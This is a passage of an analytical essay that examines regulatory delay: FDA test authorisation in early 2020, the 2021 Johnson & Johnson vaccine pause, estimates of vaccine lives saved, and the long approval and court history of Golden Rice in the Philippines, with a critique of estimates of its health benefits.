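The clearest regulatory failure came in February 2020. Hospital and university laboratories normally design and use their own tests without asking the FDA, but once the government declared an emergency, they needed the agency's authorization to test for the new virus. On 4 February the FDA authorized a test from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), but a faulty component made the kits unusable in most of the state laboratories that received them. The FDA waited until 29 February to let qualified laboratories use their own tests before receiving authorization.

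South Korea authorized a private company's test on 4 February as well, and by the end of the month it had tested tens of thousands of people, while American laboratories had tested a few thousand at most. In Seattle, a team led by the flu researcher Helen Chu tested some of its stored swabs without permission and found an infected teenager who had not travelled recently, which meant the virus was spreading locally.

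The test worked, laboratories were ready to use it, and the rule caused about three and a half weeks of delay. The CDC made this worse by narrowly restricting who could be tested, and shortages of swabs and chemicals would have limited testing anyway. Earlier testing would have saved lives only if the results had also changed what people did.

Sen Pei, Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman of Columbia University estimated that if Americans had started social distancing one week earlier in March, more than 30,000 fewer people would have died by early May, about half of all deaths up to then. Assuming steady exponential growth, starting two days earlier would have prevented roughly 10,000 deaths. Nobody knows whether better testing would have led governors and mayors to act even two days earlier, but they had little reason to act while official counts showed only a handful of cases.

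The FDA also made the opposite mistake, which helps show why the rule existed. In March it let companies sell antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection, without reviewing them first. Many were inaccurate, and in May the agency tightened its policy. A bad test can lead infected people to think they are safe. But the laboratories that wanted to use their own tests in February already met federal standards for complex testing, so letting them start would have been much less risky than opening the market to anyone.

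### The Johnson & Johnson pause

On 13 April 2021 the FDA and the CDC recommended pausing the use of Johnson & Johnson's single-dose vaccine. Six women had developed rare blood clots, and one had died, after about 6.8 million doses. The agencies lifted the pause ten days later and added a warning.

The other two vaccines made up more than 95 percent of the shots given so far, and supplies were growing. About 700 Americans were dying of Covid each day, nearly all of them among the roughly 130 million unvaccinated adults, a rate of about five deaths a day per million. If 3 million people still had their vaccinations delayed by two weeks, the delay would have caused around 200 deaths, and fewer if many of them switched to another vaccine within days. The FDA eventually confirmed nine deaths from the clots in about 18 million doses, so withholding 3 million doses would have prevented one or two.

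On these numbers the pause may have caused more deaths than it directly prevented. But the calculation leaves out a benefit of the pause. Doctors learned from the publicity that heparin, the usual treatment for clots, could make this kind worse.

The pause's effect on confidence is harder to estimate. In a KFF poll that month, fewer than half of adults were confident that the Johnson & Johnson vaccine was safe. Daily vaccinations peaked around the same time and then fell, but most of the people keenest to be vaccinated had already had the chance. The pause probably deterred some people, and if a few thousand elderly people permanently refused vaccination because of it, that would have mattered more than a two-week delay for the young.

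### Mulligan's price for delay

Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, estimated the monetary cost of a hypothetical six-month delay to the vaccines. He had been chief economist of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, and he credits its 2019 report on pandemic vaccines with helping the government move quickly. The paper had not been peer reviewed.

His simpler method counts only deaths. It starts from 500,000 American Covid deaths a year and a vaccine that prevents 90 percent of them:

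0.5 years × 500,000 × 0.9 × $2.1 million ≈ $0.47 trillion

He valued each life at well below the usual $10 million or so because most victims were old or ill. He relied on a 2020 estimate by the health economist Andrew Briggs that people who died of Covid would otherwise have had about four more years of healthy life on average, compared with 19 for the general population.

The second method adds the things people gave up to avoid infection. Mulligan had estimated that a full shutdown of non-essential activity cost $4.3 trillion every six months and cut private production by 25.4 percent. If vaccines raised production by 3 percent, delaying them for six months would cost 3 ÷ 25.4 × $4.3 trillion, or $0.51 trillion. If they raised it by 10 percent, the delay would cost $1.7 trillion. Adding the cost of the extra deaths brings the total to between $0.68 trillion and $2.05 trillion.

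Scaled down to the actual 32 days between Pfizer's announcement and authorization, these figures imply a cost of between $80 billion and $360 billion, which is probably still too high. Mulligan argues that a delay in approval postpones every later stage by the same amount, including manufacturing, but Pfizer was already manufacturing while it waited.

He also argues that approval delays can push people towards measures that nobody has shown to be safe or effective. Without a vaccine, people closed schools and skipped medical appointments, neither of which needed FDA approval. He quotes the economist John Cochrane's complaint that shops could sell thermometers to detect a Covid fever while the FDA blocked better tests.

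The usual death tolls leave out this cost. The evidence that caution cost lives is strongest for tests, because the rule kept a better product out of use. Schools had closed in March 2020, long before any vaccine could have been ready, so reviewing vaccines a few weeks faster would have shortened the disruption only slightly. People also took unproven drugs when a vaccine was available. American prescriptions for ivermectin, a drug for parasites, reached about 88,000 a week in August 2021, eight months after the first vaccine was authorized.

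### How many lives did the vaccines save?

Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths worldwide between December 2020 and December 2021. The figure rose to 19.8 million when they used excess deaths, which include Covid deaths that governments had not recorded as such. They fitted a model of the epidemic to the deaths in each of 185 countries, then ran it again without vaccines. The second run assumed that people took the same precautions as they had in reality, though a world without vaccines would probably have had more lockdowns and more people staying at home out of fear.

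Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues (2024), in *Global estimates of lives and life-years saved by COVID-19 vaccination during 2020-2024*, estimated a much lower total of 2.5 million deaths prevented, with a range of 1.4 million to 4 million. They multiplied the number of vaccinated people by the chance that they would otherwise have been infected, the risk of dying if infected and the vaccine's effectiveness against death. HealthDay (2025) reported the same totals when the study appeared in a journal. Vaccines prevented about 1.1 million of these deaths by November 2021, a period roughly comparable with the year Watson covered.

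Much of the gap comes from different estimates of how many people would have caught the virus. Ioannidis and colleagues assumed that, among people vaccinated before they had been infected, only 20 percent would have caught it by November 2021. Raising this to 40 percent, the top of their range, would nearly double their estimate of lives saved in that period. They also left out the protection that vaccinated people give others, but this can explain only part of the gap, since Watson and colleagues attributed 79 percent of the lives saved to direct protection.

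Other estimates are closer to the lower figure. CIDRAP's *Global COVID vaccination saved 2.4 million lives in first 8 months* describes a study of 141 countries. *Estimated Number of COVID-19 Infections, Hospitalizations, and Deaths Prevented Among Vaccinated Persons* estimates that vaccination prevented 235,000 American deaths by the end of September 2021. At the average rate that Watson and colleagues found for rich countries, vaccination would have saved about 1.7 million American lives by December. The ten-week difference between the periods cannot account for the sevenfold gap.

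We can estimate the effect of a week's delay from these totals by assuming that the people vaccinated in each period had been protected for half a year on average by the end of it. Vaccinating everyone a week later would then have lost one twenty-sixth of the benefit.

| Estimate | Deaths prevented | Deaths from a week's delay to the whole rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Watson, excess deaths, world | 19.8 million | 760,000 |
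| Watson, reported deaths, world | 14.4 million | 550,000 |
| Ioannidis, to November 2021, world | 1.1 million | 42,000 |
| US vaccinated adults, to September 2021 | 235,000 | 9,000 |

The worldwide figures differ by a factor of up to 18, and the FDA did not control the rollout in other countries, so the American figure is the relevant one for its review. That figure is close to the 8,700 deaths a week that Mulligan's simpler method gives.

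If every stage of the American rollout had happened 32 days earlier, about 41,000 more people would have lived. If only the first vaccinations in nursing homes had happened earlier, the number would be closer to Kadelka's estimate of 6,000 to 10,000. The lower range is more likely, because supply was the main limit on vaccinations by March. The FDA could have avoided some of those deaths by reviewing the application as quickly as Britain did, without giving up the large trial or the safety data.

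## What delayed Golden Rice?

Golden Rice took 21 and a half years to go from its first scientific paper to a permit for farmers, while Pfizer's Covid vaccine went from a published genetic sequence to authorization in eleven months. For most of those 21 years, scientists were still trying to breed a rice with enough beta-carotene and a good enough harvest for farmers to want it. Supporters usually blame opponents of genetic engineering for the delay, and opponents did bring the case in which a court later revoked the permit.

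### How scientists made it

Rice plants make beta-carotene in their leaves but not in the endosperm, the white part of the grain that people eat after milling. During the 1990s Ingo Potrykus, at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Zurich, and Peter Beyer, at the University of Freiburg in Germany, tried to make the endosperm produce it too. The endosperm already contains the raw material, a molecule called geranylgeranyl diphosphate. Turning that into beta-carotene takes three steps:

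1. An enzyme joins two of the molecules to make phytoene, which has no colour.
2. Phytoene loses some hydrogen and becomes lycopene, the red pigment in tomatoes. Plants need several enzymes for this, but some bacteria manage with one.
3. Another enzyme closes the ends of the lycopene molecule into rings, which makes it beta-carotene.

The team took genes for the first and third steps from daffodils and a gene for the second from a bacterium. They published the result in *Science* in January 2000. Researchers later found that the endosperm can do the third step by itself, so newer versions have only two added genes for the pathway.

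*Time* magazine put Potrykus on its cover that July and suggested that the rice could save a million children a year. The prototype could not have done that. It contained 1.6 micrograms of carotenoids (beta-carotene and related pigments) per gram, so a small child eating 100 grams of dry rice a day would have got 160 micrograms. A 2009 study of five adults who ate a later version found that the body converts about 4 micrograms of beta-carotene into 1 microgram of vitamin A. At that rate, the child would have got 40 micrograms of vitamin A a day, when a two-year-old needs about 300. The prototype was also a variety that scientists use because it is easy to engineer, and few farmers in Asia would have planted it.

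In 2001 Greenpeace said that an adult would have to eat about nine kilograms of cooked Golden Rice a day to get enough vitamin A. That figure implies that the body needs roughly 12 micrograms of the rice's beta-carotene to make one microgram of vitamin A. This now looks too pessimistic, but Greenpeace was right that the prototype contained far too little beta-carotene.

Patents held the project up less than many people expected. An audit in 2000 found about 70 patents that might cover the technology. The inventors made a deal with the company that became Syngenta, which kept the commercial rights and helped arrange free licences for farmers earning less than $10,000 a year.

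Syngenta's scientists also found that the daffodil enzyme in the first step of the pathway was limiting the prototype's carotenoid production, and they replaced its gene with one from maize. In 2005 they reported up to 37 micrograms of carotenoids per gram of rice, 23 times as much as in the prototype.

### The event that failed

Each time scientists insert genes into a plant, the new DNA lands in a different place, which can affect how the plant grows. Breeders and regulators therefore treat each insertion, or transformation event, separately. Syngenta gave the project several events in an American rice variety. Breeders at the International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) in the Philippines and at national institutes in Asia then crossed them into local varieties. This takes years, because breeders have to cross the offspring with the local variety repeatedly until the plants have the new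 genes and almost nothing else from the American parent.

The breeders chose a version of Golden Rice called GR2R and grew it at several sites in the Philippines in 2012 and 2013. On 8 August 2013, several hundred protesters broke into one of the sites, in Camarines Sur province, and uprooted the plants. Scientists around the world condemned the attack, which is still the best-known episode in the history of Golden Rice.

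The attack had little effect on the timetable. Trials at the other sites continued and showed that the plants made the intended amount of beta-carotene but yielded less grain than local varieties. Indian researchers later found a likely reason when they bred the event into a popular Indian variety. The inserted DNA had interrupted a gene that helps move a growth hormone around the plant, and their rice was stunted, with pale leaves and poor roots. By 2014 IRRI had turned to another event, GR2E, and breeders had to start crossing again.

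### The permits

The Philippine Rice Research Institute (PhilRice), a government body, developed the rice with IRRI. On 28 February 2017 the two institutes asked the Bureau of Plant Industry, which regulates genetically modified crops, for permission to sell the rice as food, and PhilRice asked to run field trials. The date comes from the Court of Appeals judgment that later stopped the rice, written by Justice Ong (2024).

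The bureau approved the field trials on 20 May 2019, almost 27 months later. It cleared the rice as food that December. In August 2020 it certified that the trials were complete, and on 21 July 2021 it gave PhilRice a permit for commercial propagation, the first any country had granted for Golden Rice. PhilRice still had to register the seed as a variety, which it did in April 2022.

Other regulators cleared Golden Rice as food sooner than the Philippines did. According to PhilRice, the agency that covers Australia and New Zealand approved it in February 2018, Canada in March 2018 and the FDA in May 2018. Philippine regulators cleared it 19 to 22 months after these approvals, finding it as safe as ordinary rice.

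Some of the extra time probably went on objections. Greenpeace and MASIPAG, a Filipino network of farmers and scientists, sent a protest letter in April 2017 and demanded a hearing. The government's anti-poverty commission held meetings about the rice in 2017 and 2018. The rules also required several departments to assess each application. The dates don't show how much of the 27 months came from each of these or from ordinary slowness. Any new rice variety needs field tests and registration, so a fair estimate of the time added by the special rules for genetically modified crops is two to three and a half years.

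Bangladesh's national rice institute applied in late 2017 for approval of a Golden Rice version of a popular local variety. Seven years later, the government had neither approved nor refused it. No lawsuit had stopped the approval, and officials knew how to approve such a crop because the country had let farmers grow a genetically modified eggplant since 2014. Bangladesh is a better example than the Philippines of a regulator delaying Golden Rice by not deciding.

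### Was the rice ready?

In a 2016 study of rice in the Philippines, the anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover found little support for the common claim that activists had kept Golden Rice from farmers. The rice had not done well enough in trial plots, and nobody had yet asked the Philippine regulator to approve it for farmers. They also argued that after the laboratory work, a seed still has to be made to suit particular fields and the people who farm them.

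In June 2016, more than 100 Nobel laureates signed an open letter calling on Greenpeace to end its campaign against genetically modified crops, and against Golden Rice in particular. They said Greenpeace had led the opposition, and asked how many poor people had to die before the world called that opposition a crime against humanity. Wilhelmina Pelegrina, a Greenpeace campaigner in the Philippines, replied that nobody was blocking the rice and that it had failed after more than 20 years of research.

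Given the facts in June 2016, Stone and Glover had the stronger argument. Nobody had applied for approval, so regulators had no application to delay. The laureates' letter relied on the rice's potential and did not mention the failed event.

Pelegrina's reply was also not quite right. Greenpeace and MASIPAG had sued in 2012 to stop field trials of Bt eggplant, which makes its own insecticide. In December 2015 the Philippine Supreme Court ruled for them, struck down the biosafety rules and halted all new applications for genetically modified crops until the government wrote new rules. The government did so in 2016, and that July the court withdrew its ruling because the trials were already over. So anyone who wanted to test a new genetically modified rice in early 2016 would have had to wait.

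Other supporters blamed regulation instead of protesters. Potrykus wrote in *Nature* in 2010 that the rice had been ready in the laboratory by 1999 and had since been delayed by rules that treated genetic engineering differently from other breeding. The science writer Ed Regis, in a 2019 book on Golden Rice, also blamed regulation more than Greenpeace. He attributed much of the delay to the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on moving genetically modified organisms between countries, which allows governments to refuse them when the science is uncertain.

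Adrian Dubock, a former Syngenta executive who has helped run the project since its early years, argues that regulation forces a public project with little money to pick one event early, before it knows how the plants will do in a farmer's field. Ordinary plant breeders grow hundreds of candidates in fields and discard the bad ones, but every genetically modified event needs its own expensive safety file, and every field test needs a permit. On this account, regulation helped cause the failed event's poor yields, which Stone and Glover described.

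Both sides can therefore be right about the years before 2014. Stone and Glover were right that the rice wasn't fit to release. Dubock and Potrykus offer a plausible explanation of why it took so long to become fit, but it is hard to test. Nobody forced the project to choose GR2R, and a team with a bigger budget could have carried two or three events through field trials under the same rules. Potrykus's date of 1999 is much too early, because the rice of 1999 would have given a child perhaps a seventh of the vitamin A she needed.

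### The judgment of April 2024

MASIPAG, Greenpeace and 12 other petitioners asked the Supreme Court for a writ of kalikasan (Filipino for "nature") in October 2022, after the agriculture secretary had rejected an appeal against the permits. The writ is a remedy for actual or threatened environmental harm that is large enough to affect people in at least two cities or provinces. The Supreme Court issued it in April 2023 and sent the case to the Court of Appeals to hear the evidence and decide.

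Some of the petitioners' evidence was about livelihoods. Two organic farmers testified that stray Golden Rice could contaminate their fields and make them lose their organic certificates. One of them admitted under cross-examination that he would not have opposed the rice if he had no certificate, though he later said he also worried about farmers' health.

On 17 April 2024 the three judges ruled for the petitioners on both Golden Rice and Bt eggplant. Ong gave three reasons for granting the writ:

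- Scientists held conflicting views about the crops, and this uncertainty created potentially severe threats to people and the environment.
- The government had issued the permits without an adequate system of monitoring.
- The developers meant to distribute the crops around the country with no reliable way of tracking them, so any harm would be national.

The first reason is the weakest. Under the 2016 rules, which the judges quoted at length, officials should not treat a lack of scientific consensus as a sign of any particular level of risk. The judges did so when they inferred "severe and grave threats" from disagreement among scientists. This supports the critics who say the judges moved towards the strong version of the precautionary principle. In giving these reasons, the judges also did not weigh the possible harm of the rice against the harm of going without it.

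The second reason, inadequate monitoring, is stronger. The rules required the Bureau of Plant Industry and other agencies to monitor permitted crops. At the hearings Geronima Eusebio, who headed the bureau's biotechnology office, said that her staff checked fields twice a season for resistant insects and effects on other species. They did not look for health problems among people who ate the crops, because assessors had found the modified rice equivalent to ordinary rice. Members of the public could file complaints on the agriculture department's website. The judges thought this useless to poor farmers with no internet connection, and concluded that the regulators were waiting for people to report problems.

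An expert witness, Dr Alonso, answered that it makes no sense to monitor for a risk that the assessment has ruled out. That is a sound way to spend a small budget, but only if the assessment is right. The petitioners' side had a counterexample. Farmers on Mindanao had crossed genetically modified corn with a local white corn and spread the result from farm to farm without a permit, and a witness said that officials took no action when people reported it. The comparison with Golden Rice is imperfect because rice mostly pollinates itself, as the environment department noted in its assessment. Golden Rice is also yellow, so a farmer or shopper could spot it.

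The judges ordered proper monitoring of the rice, but they also stopped the planting, which they could have let continue under monitoring. According to Philippine News Agency's *CA issues Writ of Kalikasan vs. Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant*, they revoked the propagation permits and told the developers to stop commercial growing and field tests. The ban was to last until the agencies submitted "proof of safety and compliance with all legal requirements", as quoted in TRT World's *Philippines blocks 'genetically modified rice' production over safety fears*. Pelegrina, who had said in 2016 that nobody was blocking the rice, called the ruling "a monumental win".

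Under the rules, a local safety committee that included an elected official also had to endorse each field trial. Ong found that the committee in the province of Isabela had no such member when it endorsed the trial in 2017, and that PhilRice asked to add one eight days after it got the permit. The lapse doesn't affect whether the rice is safe, but the developers could easily have avoided it.

The judges also thought that the government was assessing crops too quickly. Rules from 2021 limited assessments to 45 working days, to comply with a law against red tape. Eusebio told the judges that the count paused whenever assessors asked for more information, and that a review took six or seven months in practice. The judges were unpersuaded and recommended a longer period. Golden Rice had gone through the older, slower process, except for a six-month review by the environment department.

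### The appeal

Genetic Literacy Project's *Breaking news on Golden Rice* (2024) reported in May that the agriculture department had asked the court to reverse its decision. On 15 August 2024 the judges modified the decision but kept the halt on commercial growing. In November PhilRice (2024) announced that it had taken the case to the Supreme Court and asked for a temporary order suspending the ruling.

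The ban was still in force on 1 December 2025, according to a US Department of Agriculture report described in Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). The Supreme Court was still reviewing the case, and government projects to support the two crops had stopped.

By early November 2026 there was no report of a Supreme Court decision on the appeal, so the ban was almost certainly still in force. Two reports from that year could suggest otherwise. In June Davao Today, covering a statement by MASIPAG, referred to "Supreme Court rulings" that had exposed flaws in the 2021 biosafety rules. The Court of Appeals made those findings in April 2024, so the article probably confused the two courts. The Supreme Court's own rulings in these cases were the 2015 decision on eggplant, which it later withdrew, and the 2023 order that started the Golden Rice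 case. In July the biotechnology group ISAAA published *High-Zinc Rice Achieves High Yield in Ilocos Norte Pilot in the Philippines* (2026), whose summary calls the same harvest Golden Rice. The headline and the summary can't both be right, and neither mentions the end of a ban.

Supporters of the technology have meanwhile been making their case to judges. ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) describes a two-day workshop that the group ran with CropLife Philippines, a pesticide and seed industry association. Representatives of the Supreme Court and the Court of Appeals attended, and the programme included a visit to a seed plant. ISAAA had held a similar event with Bayer CropScience the year before, which included a call for a "risk-based" use of the precautionary principle.

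### A second rice with added nutrients

In April 2026, while Golden Rice was still under the ban, the Philippines approved the commercial propagation of HIZ039, another genetically modified rice developed by PhilRice and IRRI. It has extra iron and zinc to reduce anaemia and stunted growth in children. ISAAA's *HIZ039* lists an added gene that comes from rice itself and makes a substance that helps the plant move metals around. Davao Today, citing PhilRice's information sheet, reports that the rice could meet 30 to 50 percent of the iron and zinc needs of young children and of pregnant and breastfeeding women. The Solicitor General had claimed the same percentages for Golden Rice and vitamin A.

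The approval shows that the court did not outlaw all genetically modified rice. Its ruling covered two crops, and Filipino farmers were growing genetically modified corn on 741,000 hectares by 2025. The government could have used the judgment as an excuse to drop nutritious rice, but it kept approving such rice.

A court could block HIZ039 too, though. The judges objected to the 2021 rules because they set out no monitoring procedure and let propagation permits run without an expiry date, and those objections would apply to any crop approved under the same rules. MASIPAG has already called for an immediate suspension. Farmers can't buy the seed yet, and ISAAA lists variety registration, field deployment and nutritional studies as the next steps. PhilRice registered Golden Rice nine months after receiving the propagation permit, and opponents went to court six months later.

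### Where the years went

The table divides the time from the first paper to November 2026 into periods and gives a rough range for how much of each period the rules, the opponents or the courts added.

| Period | Length | What took most of the time | Added by rules, opponents or courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2000 to early 2005 | 5 years | Laboratory work to raise the beta-carotene | 0 to 2 years |
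| 2005 to early 2014 | 9 years | Breeding and testing GR2R, which yielded poorly | 0 to 5 years |
| 2014 to February 2017 | 3 years | Breeding GR2E into local varieties | 0 to 1 year |
| February 2017 to July 2021 | 4.4 years | Philippine permits and the field trials they required | 2 to 3.5 years |
| July 2021 to April 2024 | 2.8 years | Registering the variety and producing seed | 0 |
| April 2024 to November 2026 | 2.6 years | Court ban | 2.6 years |

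The ranges add up to about 5 to 14 years of delay from regulation, out of nearly 27. The total is about 5 years if the scientists would have made the same mistakes under any rules. It is about 14 if most of what Potrykus and Dubock say is right, the project lost time in its early years replacing plants that regulators would not have accepted, and breeders free to test every event in open fields would have dropped GR2R by about 2009. The higher figure also includes up to a year for the confined tests before 2017 and the freeze on applications.

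The destruction of the trial plot adds nothing to even the highest estimate of the delay, because the breeders abandoned the event grown there because of its poor yield. Activists had their largest direct effect through the courts, after the 2016 dispute. They may have had a larger indirect effect by persuading governments to write strict rules, but no one has found a way to measure that.

The range also excludes the possibility that Golden Rice was ready in 2000. The widely quoted estimate that India lost 1.4 million life-years because it lacked the crop starts from about that date.

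## How many lives would Golden Rice have saved?

The figure of 1.4 million life-years comes from *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (2014), in which the agricultural economists Wesseler and Zilberman set out to estimate the cost of India's failure to adopt the rice between 2002 and 2012. David Ropeik, who writes about risk perception, brought the number to a wider audience in a Scientific American blog post, *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems*. He wrote that the rice was "technically ready to go" by 2002, and that opposition to it had contributed to killing and injuring millions of people.

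### Two projections for India

Wesseler and Zilberman took their estimate of the rice's benefits from earlier work by Alexander Stein, H.P.S. Sachdev and Matin Qaim. The fullest account of that work is *Can genetic engineering for the poor pay off?* (2006), which the Golden Rice project's board helped to fund.

Stein and colleagues first estimated that vitamin A deficiency killed 71,625 young Indian children a year and caused 2.33 million DALYs, 88 percent of them from those deaths. They then used a survey of what about 120,000 households ate to calculate each person's vitamin A intake, and recalculated it as if some of the rice had been Golden Rice. Finally, they estimated how many deaths and illnesses the extra vitamin A would prevent, assuming that it helps the most deficient people most.

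Nobody knew how much Golden Rice Indians would eat or how much beta-carotene would remain in it by the time they ate it, so the estimates cover a low and a high scenario.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Beta-carotene per gram of rice | 14 micrograms | 31 micrograms |
| Beta-carotene needed for 1 microgram of vitamin A | 6 micrograms | 3 micrograms |
| Golden share of the rice in government ration shops | 20% | 100% |
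| Golden share of other rice | 14% (one day a week) | 50% (every other day) |
| Deaths prevented a year | 5,457 | 39,725 |
| DALYs prevented a year | 204,053 | 1.4 million |
| Cost per DALY prevented | $19.40 | $3.06 |

They also expected storage, processing and cooking to destroy 35 to 80 percent of the beta-carotene. With the low scenario's rice and an 80 percent loss, a small child who eats 100 grams of dry rice from the market each day would get an average of about 7 extra micrograms of vitamin A a day. With the high scenario's rice and a 35 percent loss, she would get about 340. The average requirement at her age is 210. The rice would therefore barely change her vitamin A intake in the first case but could end her deficiency in the second.

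Wesseler and Zilberman used the low scenario, which makes their figure look cautious, but they applied it to an earlier decade. Their source, Stein and colleagues, expected Indian farmers to get the rice in 2012 in the low scenario and 2010 in the high one, and allowed another 15 years for it to spread. Indian breeders only began working on Golden Rice in 2002. The 14 micrograms is an average for plants that Syngenta's scientists described in 2005, whereas the rice of 2002 had 1.6. On Stein and colleagues' timetable, India lost nothing in the decade Wesseler and Zilberman studied, because the rice would have reached farmers just as the decade ended.

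They also described the total as a loss "over the past decade", but it is the difference between all the future benefits of a 2002 launch and those of a 2012 launch. Discounted at 3 percent a year, these are 5.57 million and 4.14 million DALYs, which gives their 1.4 million. Without discounting, the difference is 2.04 million, or ten years at the full 204,053 a year. This is a reasonable measure of the long-run loss from a ten-year delay. But if farmers had taken up the rice steadily over 15 years, average uptake in the first ten would have been a third of the final level, and the loss within the decade about 680,000 DALYs.

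The deaths are also far fewer than the millions Ropeik's readers might suppose. Stein and colleagues counted 28.5 DALYs for each child who died, because they too discounted future years. In their low scenario, the 1.4 million DALYs represent about 38,000 child deaths, plus blindness and other illness.

Critics pointed out that the rice had not been ready in 2002. Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, replied that they had relied on the expectations of experienced rice breeders and genetic engineers. They said that regulation had then slowed the work, and cited Dubock's argument that it made testing several events at once too expensive. That slowdown cannot explain why the rice had so little beta-carotene in 2002, which was a laboratory problem. Wesseler and Zilberman also wrote that Golden Rice was a "numerical example" for a method of valuing delay, but still concluded that misguided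 regulation had caused the loss of millions of healthy life-years.

### What the $199 million a year means

Wesseler and Zilberman used a real-option model, which applies the idea from finance that being able to decide later has value. They reasoned that a government that holds back a cheap and useful crop must believe approval has some further drawback, such as lost votes or budgets. They called this drawback the perceived cost and asked how large it had to be for waiting to make sense.

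In the model, a government that approves the rice now collects the net benefit N and accepts the perceived cost for good. If it waits, news about the perceived cost arrives at some unknown time, on average after 1/h years. With probability q the fears turn out to be unfounded, and the government approves the rice and collects N late. Otherwise it never approves it and gets nothing. At a discount rate of μ, waiting is worth q × N × h/(μ + h), so the government prefers to wait if the perceived cost is higher than:

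G* = N × (μ + (1 − q) × h) / (μ + h)

They set N at $2.76 billion by valuing each DALY at $500. They put μ at 2.955 percent, q at one half and h at 0.1, the last of which means an expected wait of ten years. Waiting is then worth $1.07 billion, and the perceived cost has to be at least $1.70 billion. Spread over ten years with interest, that is $199 million a year, which they took as a measure of the opposition's economic power.

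This figure is the smallest dollar value that a government that otherwise wanted the rice could have placed on its fears for a ten-year wait to be rational. It is not money that anyone paid or lost. It also depends heavily on q, which was chosen without evidence. If the government had thought it 90 percent likely that the fears were unfounded, the figure would have been $0.84 billion, and at 10 percent it would have been $2.55 billion.

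The more serious problem is that the model treats the whole wait as evidence of opposition. If breeders haven't finished a crop, the lack of approval doesn't show that the government saw a cost in approving it. The model would fit Bangladesh better, because an application there has long been undecided.

A higher h means that news will come sooner, and it lowers the threshold whatever the Indian numbers are. A government that expects an answer next year loses little by waiting, so even modest doubt is enough to hold up approval. Wesseler and Zilberman concluded that opponents gain most by raising new concerns just before a decision. That seems right, and it applies whether or not the concerns are sound.

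### Does vitamin A keep children alive?

Most of the burden in the Indian projections comes from deaths, so the projections are only as reliable as the evidence that vitamin A prevents them. That evidence was once very strong. In 1986 Alfred Sommer and colleagues reported that, in a trial in Aceh, Indonesia, mortality was about a third lower among children in villages that received vitamin A capsules. *Vitamin A supplementation for preventing morbidity and mortality in children* (2010), a review for Cochrane, a network that pools the results of medical trials, combined 17 trials with 194,795 children and found 24 percent fewer deaths among those given vitamin A.

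The largest trial, DEVTA, enrolled about a million children in Uttar Pradesh, in northern India, between 1999 and 2004. Staff at village childcare centres in half of the areas gave children a high-dose vitamin A capsule every six months. Shally Awasthi, Richard Peto and colleagues reported in 2013 that mortality was only 4 percent lower in those areas, with a margin of error running from an 11 percent reduction to a 3 percent increase.

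Sommer and other vitamin A researchers objected that the trial had been run cheaply, with too little supervision to know how many children had swallowed the capsules. The investigators estimated that 86 percent had, which is surprisingly high compared with the government's own programme. But in the sample of children whose blood they tested, severe deficiency was about half as common in the vitamin A areas, so many children must have taken the capsules.

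When Cochrane's reviewers added DEVTA in 2017, the average reduction in deaths fell to 12 percent. Cochrane reports that a search up to March 2021 found no new trials and left the conclusions unchanged. The 12 percent is an average of conflicting results, and most of the children were in DEVTA. Many of the older trials took place where measles was common and few children had been vaccinated against it. Vitamin A deficiency kills mainly through measles and diarrhoea, so the effect in India today is more likely to be near DEVTA's result than Aceh's.

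One trial on the other side is particularly relevant to Golden Rice, because children eating the rice would get a little vitamin A often, not a huge dose twice a year. In 1990 Laxmi Rahmathullah and colleagues reported that in Tamil Nadu, in southern India, deaths were 54 percent lower among children who received a small dose every week. The weekly dose came to about 360 micrograms a day, close to what a child would get in the high scenario and around fifty times what she would get in the low one. No trial has tested whether the 7 micrograms a day in the low scenario would save lives. That scenario's figure of 5,457 deaths comes from a formula in which mortality falls in proportion to even a tiny improvement in diet.

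### From the grain to the child

The best evidence on absorption comes from a 2012 study that has since been retracted. Guangwen Tang of Tufts University and colleagues gave 68 Chinese schoolchildren aged six to eight Golden Rice, spinach or beta-carotene in oil, with the beta-carotene labelled so that they could trace it in the blood. They reported that the children's bodies needed 2.3 micrograms of beta-carotene from the rice to make 1 microgram of vitamin A, compared with 2.0 from the oil and 7.5 from the spinach.

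The study caused a scandal in China because the researchers had not clearly told parents that the rice was genetically modified. The *American Journal of Clinical Nutrition* retracted the paper in 2015 because the researchers could not document proper consent and ethical approval. Tufts had found no reason to doubt the data. The retraction doesn't affect the 1.4 million figure, because years earlier Stein and colleagues had assumed a rate of 6 to 1, much worse than Tang's result or the 4 to 1 in adults.

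Those rates may not hold for malnourished children. Stone and Glover note in The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, that the Chinese children ate balanced meals that included fat, which the body needs to absorb beta-carotene. Children who lack vitamin A often eat little fat and have gut parasites and infections. Stone and Glover conclude that the study showed only that the rice works in children who don't need it.

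Judy Ribaya-Mercado and colleagues found in a 2007 study of Filipino schoolchildren that less than 3 grams of fat per meal was enough for the children to benefit from the beta-carotene in vegetables. The body also converts more beta-carotene when it is short of vitamin A. Infections are a stronger reason than low-fat diets to doubt the rice's benefits, and only a trial in a poor community could show how much they matter. IRRI itself said in 2013 that nobody had yet determined whether eating the rice daily improves the vitamin A status of deficient people.

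Storage may matter more than absorption. Beta-carotene breaks down in air, light and heat, and poor families often eat rice months after the harvest. The pessimistic end of Stein's range is an 80 percent loss. The rice also started with less beta-carotene than the projections assumed. Samples of GR2E, the version that regulators eventually cleared, contained only a few micrograms per gram, against 14 in the low scenario. The FDA said in 2018 that this was too little to justify a vitamin A claim on an American label, although Americans eat far less rice than the children for whom IRRI designed it.

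Golden Rice would also have to reach the families who need it. Stone and Glover report that vitamin A deficiency in the Philippines has been worst in Mountain Province, whose farmers would probably not grow a lowland variety, and in a part of Manila with no rice farms. Commercial farmers would have to supply people in both places, but in the rice-growing district Stone and Glover studied, farmers had switched to newer varieties than those carrying the golden trait. Without a higher price or a subsidy, they would have little reason to go back. Stein's plan to sell Golden Rice through India's ration shops partly avoids this problem, since the government would be the buyer.

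### Deficiency fell without it

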